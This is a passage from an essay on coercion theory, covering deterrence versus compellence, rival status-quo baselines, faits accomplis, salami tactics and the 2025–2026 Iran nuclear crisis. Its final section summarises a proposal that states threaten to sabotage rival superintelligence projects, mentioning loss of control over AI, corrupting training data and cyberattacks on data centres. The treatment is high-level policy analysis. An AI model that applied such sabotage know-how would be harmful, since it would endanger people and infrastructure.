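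They suggest that extra power could have the opposite net effect when a threat is already highly credible. In the scenario, the typical respondent thought China only as likely as not to act, so extra power could still make the threat much more convincing. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Its respondents were also ordinary citizens of a very powerful country, who may worry less about a second demand than the government of a small one would.

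Baldwin's *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979) points out that a resource that helps with one purpose can hinder another. A large army helps a state make threats, but it can also make the state's promise to stop harder to believe.

### When a sincere challenger cannot keep its word

Steps that make a challenger's threat more believable tend to make its promise to stop less believable, a trade-off Pauly calls the assurance dilemma. In May 1940 a German commander outside Rotterdam threatened to destroy the city from the air and ordered the bombers to prepare, to make the threat credible. The city surrendered, but his order to call off the raid reached the air base too late, and the aircraft dropped sixty tons of bombs.

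Some challengers are insincere from the start. Sechser notes that Austria's leaders hoped Serbia would reject their July 1914 ultimatum, because a refusal would justify war. Pauly is more interested in challengers that mean what they promise. They may have attached the same punishment to several demands, so meeting one brings no relief. Allies or a legislature may be able to punish the target independently. The target's concession may also reveal something that makes the challenger angrier or more ambitious.

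He looked for these problems in disputes over nuclear weapons. He counted 21 attempts to stop a nuclear programme by threatening sanctions or force, and studied four targets in detail: South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. His sources include South African government papers, recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings with his advisers, the archives of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and interviews. For each time a target's leaders reconsidered their policy, he rated how credible they found the threat and the assurance. He then compared moments when a target conceded with earlier moments when it had refused.

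In 1977, after Soviet satellites had photographed a test site in the Kalahari Desert, foreign governments threatened to punish South Africa, and it called off a nuclear test. Pauly rates the threatened harm as low and the assurance as medium. By 1985 the threatened harm was severe, but South Africa still refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty because its leaders expected sanctions over apartheid whatever they did about nuclear weapons. The Reagan administration tried to separate the two issues until Congress passed comprehensive sanctions against apartheid. South Africa later dismantled its bombs, but Pauly attributes this mainly to the approaching end of white rule, so it is not evidence for his theory.

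Iraq destroyed its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, but admitted only what it thought its opponents already knew. As the decade went on, its leaders decided that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and he chose to do without the inspectors.

Libya's government, by contrast, gave up its nuclear programme in 2003. The usual explanation is that the invasion of Iraq frightened Muammar Qaddafi. Pauly finds that when the threat became more credible, Qaddafi asked for more assurance before he would concede. British and American negotiators kept out officials who might have wrecked the deal. They also showed the Libyans intelligence they had already gathered, so that a confession would reveal little new. In 2011 British and American air power helped overthrow Qaddafi,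 and North Korean officials have since cited his fate as a reason to keep their weapons.

Pauly credits the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran partly to American efforts to separate the nuclear demands from other demands. But when Brailovska interviewed him for *The Limits of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), he said the current war was making Iran look much less like a success.

The evidence is strongest for South Africa and Iraq, where documents and recordings show what leaders said in private. For Libya, Pauly relies more on the recollections of British and American participants, who have an interest in how the story is told. His claim that some assurance is always necessary is also hard to square with Iran, which scaled back its weapons work in 2003 under severe threats although nobody had tried to reassure it. Pauly replies that the concession was partial, and that a target facing worse punishment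 will settle for a weaker assurance. This may well be true, but it makes the claim hard to refute, because almost any concession will fit it. His narrower finding that leaders sometimes defy threats they fully believe, because they expect to suffer either way, is more secure.

### Are a deterrer's promises any better?

Schelling remarked that ordinary blackmailers find assurances troublesome when their threats are compellent. One can object that a blackmailer's promises are doubtful whether he is compelling or deterring. Suppose he holds damaging photographs of a witness. He can demand money, which is compellence, or warn the witness not to testify, which is deterrence. Either way he keeps the photographs, so even if he has stayed silent so far, he can still publish them or make a new demand later.

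States can be in the same position. In October 1950 American troops crossed the 38th parallel into North Korea while Washington was trying to keep China out of the war. According to the political scientist Thomas Christensen, whose account Cebul and colleagues summarise, the crossing persuaded Mao that the Americans were aggressive, and he dismissed their later promises of restraint. The United States was practising deterrence, but its troops were advancing, so its conduct did nothing to confirm those promises.

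The objection shows that deterrence alone does not make a promise believable. A promise is more believable when the target can observe a record of restraint before it has to give anything up, and a deterrer who is taking no action is more likely to have such a record. A compeller can build one too. For example, a blackmailer who has taken the same monthly payment for ten years and kept quiet is more believable than one who made his first threat yesterday.

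Deterrence and compellence still differ in what the target can do if the promise is broken. If the blackmailer publishes the photographs anyway, the witness who stayed silent can usually still testify, but the victim who paid will not get the money back. Similarly, a state that has stayed behind a line can often still cross it later, but one that has handed over its fortifications will find them hard to recover. The deterred target loses this advantage if the chance to act has passed, for instance because the trial is over.

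### Making the promise believable

A third party can sometimes guarantee a bargain. The political scientist Barbara Walter has argued that outside powers can help end civil wars by guaranteeing each side's security. But few guarantors can make a great power keep its promise. In 2023 the United States agreed to release $6 billion of frozen Iranian oil revenue in return for five detainees, with Qatar overseeing the money. Iran freed the detainees in September. After Hamas, which Iran supports, attacked Israel, the United States pressed Qatar to freeze the funds again before Iran had used any.

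Pressure also has to be reversible, which can be a problem with economic sanctions. A challenger keeps a promise not to bomb by doing nothing, but it has to act to lift sanctions already in force. A 2017 American law restricted the president's power to lift certain sanctions on Russia and gave Congress at least 30 days to vote on some changes. The law may have made the United States look more determined, but it also left the Russian government less sure that a deal with the White House would end the sanctions.

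Pauly recommends tying each punishment to a separate demand, so that meeting one demand brings some relief. He also suggests giving sanctions an expiry date, which would spare politicians from voting for what looks like a reward to an enemy. However, the target may simply wait for the sanctions to expire.

Compliance itself occasionally weakens the threat. In 2016 Turkey threatened to send Syrian refugees into Europe unless the European Union helped pay for their care. The money would pay to house and feed the refugees in Turkey, which gave Turkey less reason to send them away. But Turkey still controlled its side of the border and could make the same threat again.

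A state can most directly ease a target's fear of a second demand by having limited aims, provided the target believes in them. Cebul and colleagues cite Bismarck, who took no territory from Austria after defeating it and then used a series of treaties to persuade Germany's neighbours that it wanted nothing more. In 1962, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its missiles. Pauly thinks this promise mattered more than the secret concession on the missiles in Turkey, because the historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali found that Khrushchev was preparing to accept Kennedy's letter of 27 October, which did not offer that trade. Cuba had feared an American invasion before the missiles arrived, so the promise both withdrew the threat made during the crisis and gave Khrushchev something he had wanted from the start.

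A state's claim that its aims are limited is also easier to believe when its demand has an obvious stopping point, such as a return to the border, as long as both governments agree on which border is meant.

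## Which status quo: rival ways to set the baseline

When a government orders a newly landed garrison off an island that it claims, whether it is preserving the status quo or changing it depends on the baseline. Writers and governments use four:

- **Present possession:** what each side physically holds or does when the threat is made.
- **The earlier or legal order:** what each side held before the latest change, or holds by recognised title.
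- **The expected course of events:** what the target expected to have if nobody had threatened it.
- **What is morally owed:** what each side has a right to expect from the other.

Under each baseline, a threat is deterrent if complying would leave the target where the baseline puts it, and compellent if complying would move the target away from it. The order to leave the island is compellent if the baseline is present possession, but deterrent if the baseline is the legal order and the government giving the order has good title. If the baseline is the expected course of events, the answer depends on whether the garrison's government had counted on keeping the island. If the baseline is moral, the answer might depend on what the islanders want.

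### What each side holds now

Researchers who count threats need a rule that different people will apply the same way. Sechser used present possession as the baseline for the Militarized Compellent Threats dataset, which lists 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001. An episode qualifies if one state explicitly demanded that another change the status quo and threatened to use force if it refused.

Sechser counts a threat as compellent only if it demands a material change. A demand to reverse a policy does not qualify if the state has not yet carried out the policy, or if the policy has no practical effect. In 1950 Zhou Enlai, China's premier, warned the United States not to cross the 38th parallel into North Korea. Washington had already approved the crossing, so some scholars call the warning compellent. Sechser excludes it because American troops had not yet crossed.

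The challenger must also threaten to use force if the target refuses, either in words or through public military moves that accompany the demand. Threats between states already at war do not count, because one side has taken the first violent step. Both parties must be states, which excludes threats against rebels, terrorist groups and international organisations. The messenger can be anyone the target believes speaks for the challenger's government, so Robert Kennedy's message to Dobrynin in 1962 counts.

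Schelling thought a compellent threat needed a deadline. Sechser does not require one, observing that challengers rarely state a deadline explicitly because leaders like to keep their options open. He also includes threats that were probably insincere, because that is often obvious only in hindsight. Each episode has one target and one threat of force, so a long list of Japanese demands on China in 1936 counts as one episode, while the Soviet threat against Britain and France during the 1956 Suez crisis counts as two.

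The rule is most contentious when applied to things a state has already seized. If a state occupies disputed land and then threatens the previous owner to make it renounce its claim, Sechser treats the threat as deterrence, because the previous owner can comply by doing nothing. In 1996 Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on Imia, an Aegean island that Turks call Kardak, and each warned the other to drop its claim. The dataset leaves out both warnings, as well as threats meant to make a state recognise a breakaway territory. Sechser says the rule implies no judgement about who rightfully owns anything.

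Using present possession as the baseline has the advantage of matching how coercion works. Once Iraq held Kuwait in 1990, the American-led coalition had to take the next step and set a deadline, and Iraq could comply only by retreating in public. The coalition's demand therefore counts as compellent under this baseline, even though the coalition was upholding a recognised border.

The present-possession rule works less well when a change is already under way. Kennedy's warning of September 1962 counts as deterrence under this rule because the missiles were not yet in Cuba, but the Soviet Union would have had to call off an operation it had already begun in order to comply.

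### Acting, abstaining and what comes next

Preserving the status quo can also require action. Before Castro cut off the water to Guantánamo, the United States might have used a threat to make him keep it running. To comply, he would have had to continue supplying the water.

J. David Singer's scheme, which Schelling recommended in a footnote, can handle such cases. It uses three facts: whether the influencer wants the target to act or abstain, whether the target is acting or abstaining now, and which it is likely to do without any threat or offer. Each has two possible values, so there are eight combinations. Threats matter most in the four where the target is otherwise likely to do the opposite of what the influencer wants. In the other four, the target is already likely to do what the influencer wants, although the influencer may still want to make sure.

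| What the influencer wants | What the target does now | What it would probably do next | Example | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | Abstains | Act | "Do not cross the line" | Deterrence |
| Abstain | Acts | Go on acting | "Stop flying over our territory" | Compellence |
| Act | Acts | Stop | "Keep the water running" | None agreed |
| Act | Abstains | Go on abstaining | "Hand over the island" | Compellence |

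Baldwin, in *Inter-nation influence revisited* (1971), objected to making present behaviour part of the definition of influence. In his view, influence is the difference between what the target does and what it would otherwise have done, so a threat that keeps Castro from closing the valve changes his behaviour as much as one that makes him reopen it. The target's present behaviour may still help to predict what it will do next, and may affect how it reacts to a demand.

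This is a sound point about influence in general. Present behaviour can still help distinguish deterrence from compellence, since even Baldwin allows that people may react differently when told to carry on than when told to change. But the point does suggest another baseline, the future the target would otherwise have had.

### What the target expected

Baldwin, in *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971), used the target's expectations as the baseline for telling rewards from punishments. A $100 bonus is not a reward for a man who expected $200, and a $100 pay cut is not a punishment for a man who expected to lose $200. "No bonus tomorrow unless you work hard today" is a threat if said the day before the firm usually pays its Christmas bonuses, but an offer of something extra if said the day after.

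The same idea can sort demands into deterrent and compellent ones. When Zhou issued his warning, the American government already expected its troops to be in North Korea soon, so staying south of the parallel meant giving up an advance it was counting on. By this baseline, the warning was compellent. The baseline also helps explain why a government may resist giving up something it has never held as if it already had it. This reaction fits psychological research on how people judge losses from a reference point.

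Baldwin warned analysts not to substitute their own expectations for the target's. Many Americans thought of foreign aid as a reward, while many of the governments receiving it saw it differently. He set the baseline at the target's expectations just before the attempt to influence it began, because the attempt is meant to change them. Those expectations keep changing afterward. A government that receives a subsidy every year comes to rely on it, so the donor can later threaten to withhold what began as a reward.

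He conceded that a real target's expectations are hard to establish. Governments rarely publish them, and they have reason to exaggerate how sure they were of getting what a threat denied them. When deterrence is long-standing, there may also be no clear moment before the threat from which to take the baseline. Nobody knows what Soviet leaders in 1975 would have expected to control if NATO had never existed. The same problem makes it hard to estimate the autonomous probability of a Soviet attack, meaning its probability without the threat.

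Using the expected course of events as the baseline also favours ambitious states. A government that confidently plans to conquer its neighbour expects to own the neighbour's land. If an ally then promises to defend the neighbour, the would-be conqueror counts as the victim of compellence under this baseline.

### The earlier or legally recognised order

Governments in a crisis usually appeal to law or to the recent past, as Kennedy did over the missiles in Cuba and the coalition did over Kuwait. This baseline works best when the change is recent and the old boundary was clear. It also shows which side upset the previous arrangement, which a baseline of present possession does not.

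The earlier situation can differ from the legal one. The 38th parallel began as a line between Soviet and American occupation zones in 1945, and neither Korean government accepted it as a permanent border. Meeting a demand to return to it in 1950 would have restored the earlier situation without settling which government had legal title to which territory.

When both sides claim title, the law may not supply a baseline until a court or a treaty decides between them. A historical baseline depends on the date chosen, and each side can choose the date that suits it. Even when title is clear, it doesn't determine who has to move. Under a legal baseline, the demand that Iraq leave Kuwait preserved the status quo and so counts as deterrent, but Iraq had to make a humiliating retreat to comply. That made the demand much harder to obey than "do not cross the line."

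### What each side owes the other

The philosopher Robert Nozick faced a similar problem when he tried to distinguish threats from offers in his 1969 essay *Coercion*. He proposed that a threat makes the consequences of an act worse than they would have been in the normal and expected course of events, while an offer makes them better. But "expected" can mean either what someone predicts or what someone is morally entitled to.

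Nozick imagined a slave whose owner beats him every morning. One day the owner says he will not beat him tomorrow if he does a certain task. This is an offer if the baseline is what the slave expects, because his day would improve, but a threat if the baseline is how the owner ought to treat him. Nozick argued that when the expected and the morally required course of events differ, the baseline is whichever one the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten at all, so the owner's proposal is a threat.

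World Politics Review's *The Changing Nature of Coercive Power* gives a milder example, in which someone offers inadequate pay to a starving man. One observer may call this a free bargain and another coercion, plausibly because they disagree about whether the man was owed help.

The moral baseline is attractive in politics because it stops a state from treating a long-standing abuse as a neutral starting point. A colony that threatens to revolt unless the colonial power leaves is demanding a change in possession, but under this baseline the demand is only for what the colony was always owed.

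Nozick's solution is hard to apply to states. The slave is plainly the wronged party, but in a territorial dispute both governments usually say they are. If each government may choose the baseline, it will choose the one that makes it the victim of compellence. An analyst could decide which claim is just, but would then have to settle the dispute before classifying the threats made in it.

### The quarrel over the deterrence cases

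Disagreement about the baseline contributed to one of the best-known disputes in the study of deterrence. In *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (1984), Paul Huth and Bruce Russett tested a model of extended deterrence on 54 historical crises in which one state threatened another and an outside power warned the first state off. They later worked with a list of 58 such crises and judged that the warning had succeeded in 34.

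Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed the same history in 1990. Fearon (2002) reports in *Selection Effects and Deterrence* that they accepted only 10 of the cases as genuine tests of deterrence and found at most two successes among them.

Lebow and Stein objected in part that many of the cases could equally be compellence. In 1903 the province of Panama revolted against Colombia, and the United States threatened to defend it if Colombia invaded. Huth and Russett treated this as deterrence. Lebow and Stein argued that the threat forced Colombia to accept Panama's independence by keeping it from crushing the revolt. They made the same argument about American threats against China in the 1950s. Washington said it was only defending Taiwan, but Beijing saw the United States as imposing an "unnatural division of its country".

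In *Testing Deterrence Theory*, Huth and Russett (1990) rejected Lebow and Stein's charge that they had confused deterrence with compellence. They replied that several cases Lebow and Stein had labelled as compellence, including Britain's confrontation with Turkey in 1922, also contained deterrent threats, and that Lebow and Stein's definition of compellence shifted from case to case. Huth and Russett had already excluded some cases as compellence because the defender issued its threats only after the fighting had killed more than 200 to 250 people. They used "attacker" to mean only the state that made the first military move or verbal threat in a given sequence of events, and conceded that "initiator" might have been a better label.

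Their reply is reasonable, since a single crisis can contain both kinds of threat. But choosing where to start the sequence of events means choosing a baseline. Colombia's move to suppress the revolt in Panama is a response if the story starts with the revolt, but a threat to attack if it starts the following week.

Neither side was entirely consistent about legal title. Lebow and Stein pointed out that Goa was formally part of Portugal, and Tripoli formally part of Turkey, so threats to defend them were direct rather than extended deterrence. Huth and Russett agreed about the formal position but coded both places as colonies because, they said, other states had treated them that way.

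Lebow and Stein rejected most of the disputed cases for a reason that a different baseline would not have changed. They thought there was too little evidence that the attacker had seriously intended to attack, or the defender to defend, and they wanted documents and careful historical reconstruction. Huth and Russett relied on visible behaviour, such as statements and troop movements, and objected that their critics had offered no rules that other researchers could apply. Fearon thinks both sides missed a selection effect. A state that challenges a defender it already expects to fight must want its prize very badly, so it is unlikely to back down when the defender issues a warning. Among crises, the most believable warnings will therefore tend to fail most often. By insisting on credible threats, Lebow and Stein kept the cases in which failure was most likely.

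Later researchers tried to fix the data. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* tightened the criteria for an immediate deterrent threat, added compromise as an outcome between success and failure, and presented new cases from 1895 to 1985. *Practicing Coercion* argues that historical records alone are unlikely to settle the dispute, because both sides have good reasons for their readings. It also finds that Lebow and Stein's data supported the core hypotheses of deterrence theory more than the data compiled by the theory's defenders did.

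### Five disputes, four baselines

The choice of baseline matters most in cases like these. The table below uses Crimea as a current example. Russia seized it from Ukraine in 2014, and the threat is Russia's warning to Ukraine not to take it back. The UN General Assembly voted 100 to 11 that March to affirm Ukraine's recognised borders, which include Crimea.

| Threat | Present possession | Earlier or legal order | What the target expected | What is morally owed |
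|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panama, 1903: the United States warns Colombia not to retake it | Deterrence: the rebels held it | Compellence: it had been Colombian | Compellence, if Colombia expected to crush the revolt | Depends on whether Panama had a right to secede |
| Korea, 1950: Zhou warns the United States not to cross the 38th parallel | Deterrence: American troops had not crossed | Deterrence by the pre-war line; legal title disputed | Compellence: Washington had approved the crossing | Depends on what North Korea forfeited by attacking |
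| Taiwan, 1950s: the United States warns Beijing not to attack | Deterrence: the rival government held it | Disputed: both governments claimed to be China's | Compellence, if Beijing expected to finish the civil war | Depends on the weight given to national unity and to the islanders' wishes |
| Imia/Kardak, 1996: each side plants a flag and warns the other | Deterrence by whichever side had just planted its flag | Disputed: both claimed title | Compellence, if each expected to keep its claim | No clear answer apart from title |
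| Crimea, since 2014: Russia warns Ukraine not to retake it | Deterrence: Russia holds it | Compellence: most governments regard it as Ukrainian | Compellence in 2014; less clear as the occupation continues | Compellence, unless Moscow's claim to be protecting the inhabitants is accepted |

If present possession sets the baseline, the threat in every row counts as deterrence. These are hard cases, so the pattern would not hold for a random selection of threats. But it shows that when ownership is in dispute, the rule favours whoever is in place, however long they have been there.

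### When the seizer becomes the defender

Under the material rule, a state that takes an island one day is deterring its neighbour the next, and the neighbour becomes the challenger if it demands the island back. Critics can fairly say that this rule gives the more respectable role to the state that seized the island.

The criticism is easy to answer where it concerns wording. In Sechser's dataset, "challenger" means the state that makes the demand, and readers who take it to mean "aggressor" will misread the data. For example, the United States is the challenger in the 1990 episode with Iraq, even though Iraq had invaded Kuwait.

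The rule also describes a real advantage. After seizing the island, the new occupier can wait, like the parked driver in Schelling's example, while the neighbour has to start the fighting or apply pressure some other way. A state can gain the same advantage without seizing anything. Chiang Kai-shek, who led the government on Taiwan, moved a large share of his best troops to Quemoy, where it would have been very hard for them to withdraw under fire. That left them little choice but to resist an attack, and the United States little choice but to help them. Schelling thought this was a shrewd move from Chiang's point of view.

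A new occupier lacks the record of restraint that an old one has, so its promise to go no further is harder to believe. The material rule puts both occupiers in the same category. Researchers could keep the rule but also record when possession last changed and who changed it, and then test whether threats to protect a recent seizure fail more often.

The more serious difficulty is that the seizure itself goes unrecorded. A fait accompli is a unilateral change made before the other side can respond, so it involves no demand and nothing for the other side to concede. A dataset of compellent threats will not include it, and neither will a dataset of deterrent threats unless somebody issued a warning. Altman (2017), in *By fait accompli, not coercion*, finds that between 1918 and 2016 states seized territory by fait accompli 112 times, while publicly declared threats led another state to give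 up territory only 13 times.

These figures include only successful gains, not failed attempts, so they do not show that seizing land works more often than threatening. They also leave out private threats, which may be easier to obey for the reasons Schelling gave. But private threats are unlikely to close a gap of more than eight to one. A study of compellence alone would miss most of the cases in which states have taken land from each other over the past century.

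Crimea is the standard modern example of a fait accompli. Russia sent troops to occupy the peninsula rather than demanding it and threatening to attack if Ukraine refused. According to the U.S. Army War College's *Defining and deterring faits accomplis*, Ukraine lost 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and nearly all of its navy, with one Ukrainian casualty.

Threats still matter in such cases, but they come later. In briefing slides, the research company NSI (2018) notes that a state does not need credibility to make a gain this way, though credibility helps it keep control afterwards. The Russian government did not have to convince anyone in advance that it would fight for Crimea, but it did have to discourage Ukraine from trying to recover it. This counts as deterrence if the baseline is present possession. A state can therefore use deterrent threats to keep what it has gained by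 expanding, so it is risky to assume that a state that mostly deters is content with what it has.

Altman compiled data on 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024 for his book *Taking Territory*. According to Dartmouth's Dickey Center, he finds that before 1945 states often started a war and then tried to occupy large areas, whereas they now tend to seize small areas and then try to avoid war. This gamble can fail if a state misjudges what the victim will tolerate, and he traces many of the wars since 1945 to such mistakes.

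### Taking a little at a time

A state can reduce that risk through salami tactics, a series of encroachments each too small to provoke the response that the whole would bring. Schelling illustrates them with a child who is told not to go into the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his feet in. Then he stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before. He wades about without going deeper, then goes a little deeper and argues that his depth averages out. Before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

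The method works because few commitments are exact. No government will start a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border. A state can therefore test a commitment with a small trespass and, if the other side objects, say that it was accidental or unauthorised. If nobody objects, the trespass becomes a precedent. If the baseline is what each side currently holds, every unanswered step also moves the baseline, so a threat to protect the latest gain counts as deterrence.

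Suppose a defender values a province at 30 and would lose 20 by fighting a war to protect it, so it would fight to save the whole province. If a rival takes the province in ten slices worth 3 each, no single slice is worth a war. A far-sighted defender would count the later slices too. Its expected loss from yielding the first slice is 3 + *r* × 27, where *r* is its estimate of the chance that yielding will lead to the loss of all the others. Assuming that a war would save the province, it should fight over the first slice if *r* is above about 63 per cent. It also has to decide early, because once the rival has taken four slices, the rest is worth only 18. If a war could save only what remained, the defender would not fight even if it were certain to lose the rest by yielding.

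The rival also cannot be sure which slice will bring a response. Schelling suggested that a state unable to mark every boundary with a trip-wire might do nearly as well with an occasional booby trap, by reacting at unpredictable times to trespasses it could have ignored. He thought the Soviet Union had used salami tactics in Cuba for a long time before 1962, apparently without realising that the United States would tolerate only so much.

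## Threats to stop something already under way

A government that lets its rival's first few encroachments pass must then demand that the rival stop something it has already begun. Schelling observed that such a demand has some of the character of compellence, even when the government thinks of it as deterrence. His examples of acts a state might want to end include spy flights, blockades, electronic jamming, holding prisoners and occupying an island.

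A demand to stop resembles deterrence because the target does not have to hand anything over and often knows how much it must do to comply. For example, a state told to end its spy flights, or its fishing within twelve miles of a coast, must end them completely. The demand differs from deterrence because the target must visibly change its behavior, and the threatening state must set a deadline and may have to start applying pressure.

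Some activities have no clear stopping point. Even a demand to stop completely can be ambiguous when the activity is support for insurgents, as in Vietnam.

### What a state has and where it is heading

Spy flights change little from year to year, but a weapons programme progresses towards a military capability. An analyst can judge a demand to stop the programme against a static baseline (what the target has today) or a moving one (what the target would have if the programme continued). These baselines are versions of present possession and the expected course of events, respectively.

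Suppose a state is two years from its first nuclear weapon, and a neighbour threatens to bomb its laboratories unless it stops. Under the static baseline the threat is deterrent, because compliance would leave both states with the weapons they have now. Under the moving baseline it is compellent, because the target would lose a weapon it expected to have. Under either baseline, the target has to stop work on the weapon to comply. The neighbour can truthfully say that it is preserving the balance of power, and the target that it is being forced to change its policy.

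The moving baseline also helps explain why the same threat may work early and fail late. Suppose the target values the weapon at 80, its expected harm from refusing to stop, *p* × *H*, is 50, and its chance of finishing the weapon without interference is *s*. Leaving aside the money it would save, the target gives up about *s* × 80 by stopping. When *s* is 0.25, it would give up 20, less than the expected harm, so it stops. Once *s* passes 0.625, it would give up more than 50, so it continues. The threat may also weaken once the target has the weapon, because attacking a nuclear-armed state is more dangerous. The demand is most likely to succeed early, when it is hardest to show that the target intends to build a weapon.

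### Iran's nuclear programme in 2025 and 2026

Enriching uranium raises its share of the isotope uranium-235. The same centrifuges can produce the low share that power reactors need or the roughly 90 per cent that weapons need. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran later abandoned the limits.

President Trump opened new talks in April 2025 and gave Iran 60 days to reach an agreement. On 12 June, just after the deadline, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found Iran in breach of its obligations. Iran responded by announcing a third enrichment plant, according to Gulf News' *Timeline traces rise of crisis, collapse of deal, war and fragile ceasefire*. Israel attacked the next day. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran* records that American aircraft then struck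 nuclear sites at Fordow, Isfahan and Natanz, that Iran fired on an American base in Qatar, and that a ceasefire followed.

These strikes were largely brute force. The IAEA judged that they had delayed the programme by only months. Iran then barred inspectors from the bombed sites. It still had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which Davenport (2026), in *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks*, describes as probably intact but out of reach beneath the damage.

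In early 2026 the United States and Iran held three rounds of talks through Oman while American forces gathered in the region. The United States wanted Iran to end all enrichment, though satellite images showed no sign that Iran had resumed it. An official familiar with the talks told Davenport that Iran had offered to pause enrichment, later limit it to the needs of its reactors, accept monitoring and stop accumulating enriched uranium gas. American officials said Iran had refused their offer of a permanent supply of free reactor fuel and was not serious about a deal. The two sides were therefore much closer on what Iran would do immediately than on what it could do later.

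Oman's foreign minister reported substantial progress after the third round of talks, on 26 February. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Trump's stated aims included destroying Iran's missiles and navy, preventing it from ever having a nuclear weapon, and cutting its support for allied militias. He also urged Iranians to overthrow their government. Iran struck Israel and American bases in the Gulf states, and restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. The United States later blockaded Iran's ports.

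In March, Trump threatened to destroy Iran's power plants unless it opened the strait within 48 hours. He then postponed strikes on energy infrastructure for five days, citing productive conversations, but the speaker of Iran's parliament denied that any negotiations had taken place. *Trump Seeks Deal With Iran to End War* (Davenport, 2026) reports that Washington also sent a 15-point plan that largely repeated its earlier demands. Iran rejected the plan. Its own reported terms included fees from ships using the strait, an end to all sanctions, reparations and the closure of American bases in the Gulf. Iran had asked for less before the war, and Davenport takes the increase as a sign that its new leaders thought they had gained leverage.

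A ceasefire in early April reduced the fighting but did not end it. AP's *US launches new strikes on Iran* (2026) reports that the United States bombed Iran again in June, after Trump warned that Iran would "pay the price" for stalled negotiations. Days later the two governments agreed on an interim memorandum. According to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026), the draft required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States to waive sanctions, though not to end them permanently. The memorandum also called for reopening the strait and holding 60 days of talks on a final agreement. Those talks ended on 17 August without an agreement, and by then both sides had resumed their strikes.

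### Classifying the demands

Each main demand on Iran can be judged by what Iran had at the time and where it was heading.

| Demand on Iran | What Iran had at the time | Static baseline | Moving baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never build a nuclear weapon | No weapon | Deterrence | Compellence only if Iran was planning to build one |
| Abandon the nuclear programme, spring 2025 | Working enrichment plants | Compellence | Compellence |
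| End all enrichment, February 2026 | Damaged plants and no sign of enrichment | Deterrence, if Iran only had to stay stopped | Compellence: Iran wanted to enrich again |
| Dismantle the plants and give up the enriched uranium | Damaged plants and about 440 kg at 60 per cent | Compellence | Compellence |
| Limit missiles and stop arming militias | Missiles and armed allies | Compellence | Compellence |
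| Open the strait within 48 hours, March 2026 | Control over most passage | Compellence | Compellence: Iran hoped to charge fees |
| Dilute the enriched uranium, June 2026 | The same stockpile | Compellence, though Iran could keep the diluted material | Compellence |

The choice of baseline affects whether a demand counts as deterrence or compellence only for the demands about weapons and about enrichment in 2026, because Iran had no nuclear weapons and was not enriching uranium at the time. The other demands required Iran to give up something it already had. McCallion (2026), in *Time To Abandon Coercion As America's Default Strategy*, argues that American threats presented as "restoring deterrence" are attempts to compel other states to give up their own means of deterring attack. This argument fits the missile demand well, but it fits the demand never to build a nuclear weapon less well,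 since Iran had none to give up and had agreed in February not to acquire one.

Iran's demands can be sorted in the same way. Lifting sanctions and closing bases would be changes under either baseline. While the bombing continued, Iran's demand for a guarantee against further attack meant asking the United States to stop, but during the ceasefire it meant asking the United States not to start again.

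Both baselines depend on facts that are hard to establish. The moving baseline requires a forecast of what Iran would have done. Trump said Iran had tried to rebuild its programme. American intelligence agencies said in their annual threat assessment only that Iran had intended to try to recover, and the IAEA's director-general saw no structured effort to make weapons. Even the static baseline has become uncertain without inspections. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports that in November the IAEA noted regular traffic at the tunnels near Isfahan where Iran is thought to keep its enriched uranium. The agency has never visited a newer enrichment facility there, which its inspectors were due to visit on the day Israel attacked in 2025.

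By December the United States and Iran were each demanding that the other stop something it was already doing. CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* reports that the American blockade had turned away 163 commercial vessels. An Iranian naval commander said traffic through the strait had fallen from more than 3,600 ships a month to five or six a day, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). Reuters' *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026) reports that Iran had sent a nuclear proposal through Qatar, but that a senior official said Iran would discuss it only after Washington met seven other demands.

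Schelling compared a blockade to a landlord turning off a tenant's water instead of evicting him. Losing water does little harm on the first day, and much of the later harm depends on the tenant's refusal to leave. But in November, Trump said the United States did not need a deal because it already had Iran's money and the strait, which gave Iran little assurance that complying would end the blockade. Iran's foreign minister wanted an agreement that would rule out another war and insisted on keeping enriched uranium in the country, according to Reuters' *Araqchi says Iran wants diplomacy to end war; Trump says terms unacceptable* (2026). Trump called Iran's terms unacceptable.

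The bombing stopped enrichment, at least at the known plants, but as of early December 2026 it had not produced a settlement on the stockpile or future enrichment. A different threat might also have failed, but the case shows a limit of using force against a programme, since destroying a plant does not remove material that its owner has hidden or buried.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose similar threats against projects to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that a state racing to build it would endanger its rivals either way, since the state might lose control of the system and put everyone at risk, or keep control and perhaps gain enough military power to dictate to everyone else. Rivals would therefore rather disable the project than wait.

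Hendrycks and colleagues use the term Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, for a standoff in which each state refrains from an all-out bid for AI dominance because it expects the others to wreck the attempt. They think this already describes the leading powers, since data centres are easy to attack and hard to protect. Burying a data centre could make construction take three to five times as long, and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

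A state would begin with espionage to find out what its rival was building. It could then move to covert sabotage, for example by corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. If that failed, it could launch overt cyberattacks on the computers, cooling systems or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make this sequence clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack on an AI project for the start of a wider war. They also want large data centres built far from cities.

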